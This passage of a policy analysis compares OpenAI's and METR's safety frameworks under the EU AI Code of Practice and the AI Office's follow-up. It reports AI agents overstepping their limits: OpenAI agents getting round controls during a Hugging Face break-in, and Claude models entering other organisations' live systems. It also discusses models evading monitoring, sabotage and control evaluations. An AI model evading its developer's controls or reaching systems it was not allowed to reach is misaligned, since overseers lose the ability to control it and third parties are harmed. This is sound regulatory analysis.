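This reply is convincing about the scope of the duty but not about guidance. The chapter gives providers little help in noticing when an agent is gradually adopting a bad strategy, beyond the instruction to use appropriate methods. The paper somewhat overstates its point about intervals, because Measure 3.5 gives independent evaluators access to models after release. However, that access does not extend to the agents that customers have built with the models.

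The chapter applies to model providers but not to other businesses that build agents with their models, even though those businesses decide which tools and permissions the agents have. A recital encourages providers to cooperate with these businesses, and Measure 9.1 requires providers to make it easier for the businesses to report serious incidents. Neither provision requires these businesses to tell the provider if their agents start to behave oddly.

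## How have providers and the AI Office applied the wording?

The European Commission's first list of Signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. According to the Commission, enforcement for Signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in another way.

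Outsiders see little of how a company interprets the chapter, because Signatories send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to deal with systemic risk.

### OpenAI's published framework

OpenAI published its summary in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the company's safety framework under a Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI may therefore follow practices that the new document doesn't mention.

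In the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI writes that it implements "appropriate safety mitigations", taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy. This repeats Measure 5.1 almost word for word but omits the requirement that mitigations be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. The section doesn't mention jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks either, so readers can't learn from it that mitigations must resist attack. The requirement still applies to OpenAI, and the full Framework may include the missing words.

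The document also gives little detail about what OpenAI would accept as evidence of robustness. Before release, the company assesses the "effectiveness" of its safeguards. It uses expert red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, and third-party evaluations to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. After release, it uses automated classifiers, human review and threat intelligence to look for signs that it needs further mitigations. It publishes no maximum jailbreak success rate, no minimum number of hours of attack and no description of the attacker a safeguard has to withstand, so a reader can't tell whether a jailbreak that takes an expert ten minutes would stop a model's release.

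OpenAI is more specific about uncertainty over capabilities. It treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may get from it in real use. In the past, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it. For safeguards that might fail, it promises only "appropriate safety margins" and safeguards proportionate to the risk.

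#### Tiers for misuse and for loss of control

For cyber-attacks, OpenAI has three tiers, which it calls measurable thresholds for decision-making. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI also has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which describe how much help a model could give, though it concentrates on biological and chemical weapons.

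The tiers for loss of control combine two abilities:

| Tier | What the model can do alone | How well it can evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks of several steps, but below expert level | Deceive people in narrow scenarios that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Roughly match a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
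| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods | Act so stealthily that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" and says they may change substantially, except for the parts on AI self-improvement. The thresholds for misuse are therefore firmer than those for misaligned behaviour. Harmful manipulation has the weakest threshold. OpenAI also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and describes no tier for it in the published summary, although Measure 4.1 requires Signatories to define tiers for each of the four specified risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

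The table describes what a model can do, as Measure 4.1 requires, but not how often it would do it unprompted. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that such tiers, which measure how well a model could hide, can miss agents that staff notice but fail to stop. OpenAI had noticed some of the agents' activity before the break-in, so their conduct alone would not have put either model in Tier 2, even though they had got round OpenAI's controls several times.

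OpenAI's definition of loss of control would cover the agents' conduct. It includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user" and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI lists misalignment with human intent or values, deception and self-improvement as causes, but omits power-seeking, self-replication and resistance to goal modification, which the chapter includes. Omitting them from a public summary isn't a breach, but it makes them easier for the company's evaluators to overlook.

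OpenAI's framework is narrower than the chapter, which covers development in general. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. The research model mainly responsible for the break-in was internal, so the framework would cover it only if evading network controls counts as circumventing oversight. OpenAI also gives incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as examples of severe harm. Smaller incidents can qualify too, but the reported harm from the break-in was far below both figures.

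### A template that providers can copy

METR, one of the two organisations that later analysed the break-in, had already written a model text for developers. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out what a hypothetical company might promise under the chapter. METR released the August 2025 version into the public domain, with bracketed notes where a company has to fill in details. METR warned that the Code does not prescribe the draft's tiers and mitigations, and that they might not be sufficient.

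METR's template turns Commitment 5 into a general promise and two lists. The company promises "appropriate safety mitigations" based on which risks it has decided are acceptable. The first list covers what the company already does, such as filtering training data, detecting abuse and keeping the model's reasoning readable. The second covers what it will add when its models reach higher capability tiers, such as admitting only vetted users at first. As in OpenAI's framework, the general promise doesn't include the clause on adversarial pressure. METR puts the detail into the tiers, each of which has its own required mitigations.

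The tier for chemical and biological weapons has the most demanding test. Before releasing a model in this tier, the company must verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming" don't reveal a universal jailbreak. The model's refusals must survive dedicated attacks, and its filters must "robustly" stop harmful outputs. METR cites research on filters for this standard. By August 2025 it could also cite company practice, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each taken the precaution of treating a model (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, respectively) as one that might have reached a similar biological threshold.

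A company that adopted this test and applied it honestly would often have to delay a release, given AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks. Thousands of hours of failed attacks by the company's own testers would be weak evidence of robustness if an outsider then succeeded in a day.

For cyber-attacks, METR asks for much less. Its tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The company must then check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking capabilities, monitor for criminal use, and make a "best-effort" attempt at refusals and filters. A company that copied this wording could try hard and still have a filter that is less robust than Measure 5.1 requires.

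METR also covers fine-tuning and open weights. If a customer's training data could substantially increase a model's chemical or biological capabilities, the company may have to check who the customer is. The company would not publish the weights of any model in that tier.

#### How the template deals with misaligned behaviour

The template has a separate tier for sabotage, which a model reaches when it could undermine safety-critical work inside the company, for example by disabling monitoring, corrupting the training of later models or running unauthorised copies of itself. In this tier the adversary is the model itself, and METR asks the company to have testers attack its argument that the safeguards are adequate. The testers use "control evaluations", which check whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to defeat them.

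METR also asks the company to use state-of-the-art alignment methods to reduce a model's propensity to sabotage, for example by avoiding training tasks that reward behaviour resembling sabotage. This duty applies during development, even before a model is capable of sabotage. If OpenAI had followed it, the company would have had a reason to ask in May whether training runs with an open message board were rewarding agents for using the board.

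However, the duty has no pass mark. The tier depends on whether a model could commit sabotage, which METR says requires high reliability on long projects. The template gives no figure for either the ability or the inclination to commit it. Most of METR's suggested evaluations for loss of control also measure ability. They include tests of machine-learning research, self-replication, stealth and strategies for subverting controls, plus surveys of how much AI speeds up the company's own staff. A company could run all of them and still not know how often its model would use a forbidden shortcut in everyday work.

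| Question | OpenAI's public framework | METR's template, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What shows that misuse safeguards are robust? | An assessment of their effectiveness, with no published pass mark | For chemical and biological risks, thousands of hours of attack without a universal jailbreak; for cyber-attacks, best effort |
| What does it ask about misaligned behaviour? | Whether the model can act alone, deceive and evade monitoring | Whether it could commit sabotage, and whether training and controls reduce the danger |
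| Are the thresholds equally firm? | No: most loss-of-control tiers are exploratory | No: the sabotage tier has no figure, though the tier for AI research does |
| Does it cover models used only inside the company? | In some cases | Yes, with extra requirements before internal use |

The template's tier for AI research shows that a threshold for loss of control can be measurable. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. But this threshold also measures capability. Neither document has a firm threshold for a propensity, which is unsurprising because Measure 4.1 makes propensities optional.

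#### The November 2025 revision

METR revised the template on 18 November 2025, partly to cover the Californian law. A new key marks which passages come from the Code or the Act, which come from the Californian law, and which are additions such as best practice. Companies that copy the text can therefore see what they could cut without dropping a legal requirement.

Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description of how a provider assesses and mitigates systemic risk. In the key, METR takes this to include how the provider will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. If METR is right, OpenAI's full Framework has to explain how its mitigations satisfy Commitment 5, including robustness, even though the public summary doesn't.

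METR made its disclaimer much stronger. In August, it had said only that the template did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. In November, it wrote that it did not believe the text was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so a Signatory that only filled in the blanks would be adopting a document that its drafters do not believe meets that requirement.

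The revision also moved the start of risk assessment from an unspecified point during development, as in the August text, to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. METR added full assessments every six months for the most capable models, subject to the Code's exemptions, and a section on risk reports for models in internal use. The revised summary also commits the company to monitoring propensities after release.

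The revision moved slightly away from the chapter's wording on robustness. The new summary requires "sufficient" safety mitigations and "robust" security mitigations. In the chapter, "robust" describes safety mitigations, so someone who read only the summary might think the word concerned the theft of model weights. The August version also had a heading, "Mitigation effectiveness", that is missing from the November table of contents. METR may have moved that material elsewhere, so the heading's absence isn't evidence that it dropped the tests.

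Under the August text, the company considers the "effectiveness and robustness" of its mitigations when deciding whether to accept a risk. This phrase seems to come from the third draft of the Code, on which METR had based an earlier version of the template. The drafters later removed the phrase from the Code. A company that kept it would be promising to consider robustness in general, including failures without an attacker, which is more than the final Measure 5.1 expressly covers.

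### What guidance has the AI Office given?

The adequacy decision of August 2025 tells providers that they can rely on the Code, but not what "sufficiently robust" means.

The Signatory Taskforce does more detailed work. Its meeting on 27 March 2026 covered harmful manipulation and forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers. Neither topic determines how strong a safeguard must be, though guidance on manipulation would help with the risk for which OpenAI has published no tier.

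The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, was more relevant to the stability of a model's behaviour. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how information about how models are used and behave in the real world could support monitoring and risk assessment after release, alongside tests done beforehand. OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, so the meeting could not have been a response to it.

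Measure 3.5 already required Signatories to monitor their models in use. A German trade article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, therefore overstates the change when it presents the result as a shift from testing before release to continuous observation. The AI Office described one way to monitor a model, which is to analyse how people use it. This matters for a provider worried about drifting goals because ordinary use produces far more tasks than any test, and so more chances to notice rare cases of drift.

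The same article reports that the AI Office lets providers rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strong evidence and a proper procedure. Such clauses usually let a company relax its precautions on the ground that its model adds little to the danger from models already available. The conditions matter for safeguard robustness because they would make it hard for a company to routinely excuse an easily defeated filter by arguing that anyone it failed to stop could use a competitor's weaker model.

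In October 2026, the Commission also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of how to interpret Commitment 8, which governs who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that EU rules should have practical effect. It gives companies a set of priorities and, for Measure 8.1, a detailed checklist.

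The Commission doesn't appear to have published a similar study of Measure 5.1. It also doesn't appear to have issued guidance on what counts as "sufficiently robust", whether a model can itself apply adversarial pressure, or when a propensity needs mitigation.

### The first requests for information

Help Net Security reports that since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. An evaluation would test a claim of robustness most directly, because the AI Office could try to break the safeguards itself without relying on a company's account of them.

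Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler gives 24 August. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. The other requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

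In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, whereas the earlier questions had not concerned a particular failure. By then, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models reached the live systems of other organisations. A configuration error had given the models internet access, and they got in through weak passwords or unprotected entry points. The article, which draws on a Euronews report, adds that the Commission had found the information the companies provided voluntarily insufficient.

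More questions followed on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, speaking to reporters in Lisbon, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports. She said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, which is a problem for any reporting duty that starts when a provider learns of an incident.

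*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises what a Commission spokesperson said about the content of the latest questions. The table matches the known subjects from August and November to the parts of the chapter they seem closest to. This matching is an interpretation, since the AI Office asks its questions under the Act rather than the Code.

| Subject of the questions | When | Closest part of the chapter | Does it depend on an attacker? |
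|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security of models | August | Commitments 5 and 6 | Only in part |
| Use of independent external evaluators | August | Rules on model evaluation | No |
| Monitoring after release | August | Measure 3.5 | No |
| How many incidents there were, and where they affected the EU | November | Commitment 9 | No |
| How the companies have changed their risk assessment, safety and security practices | November | Measures 1.3 and 7.6, Commitments 5 and 6 | No |
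| Reports that new models are technically harder to monitor | November | Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 | No |

The last row is the most relevant to the meaning of robustness. A monitor can become less useful without being attacked, because the model it watches has changed, for instance if the model stops writing out its reasoning in a readable form. Appendix 3.3 still requires a provider to consider whether its mitigations are likely to become less effective. The Commission's question suggests that it thinks the provider should explain this, but doesn't show that it would call it a failure of robustness.

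Some of the AI Office's other steps may give it evidence that providers lack or don't volunteer. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. A business could use the channel to report that its agents have started behaving oddly, though nothing in Mätzler's account suggests that the business has to. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

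### Could the Commission penalise a failure without an attacker?

By early December, the Commission had not announced any breach or fine. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, as early as December or perhaps in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Under the Act, a fine can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

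The companies' strongest defence is likely to be the Act's exemption for research and testing. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official told Euronews that the Act could still apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the official's view fits that exception only if an accident can turn a closed test into a real-world one. The November question about where the EU was affected is consistent with the official's view, because the answer would help establish the link with the EU market.

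Bloomberg's sources described another possible basis for a case, a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Such a case would focus more on whether the companies had foreseen what their agents might do and judged the risk properly than on whether a filter or sandbox was robust. It would fit the facts, since no outsider attacked either company's safeguards. It would also let the Commission act on a model's unwanted behaviour without deciding what "adversarial pressure" means.

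Checking compliance may prove harder than interpreting the wording. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others urge EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check evaluation results. The AI Office can repeat a jailbreak test fairly easily if it has access to the model. Checking a company's claim that its agents keep to their tasks would require the agents' tools, realistic work and enough runs to catch a rare failure.
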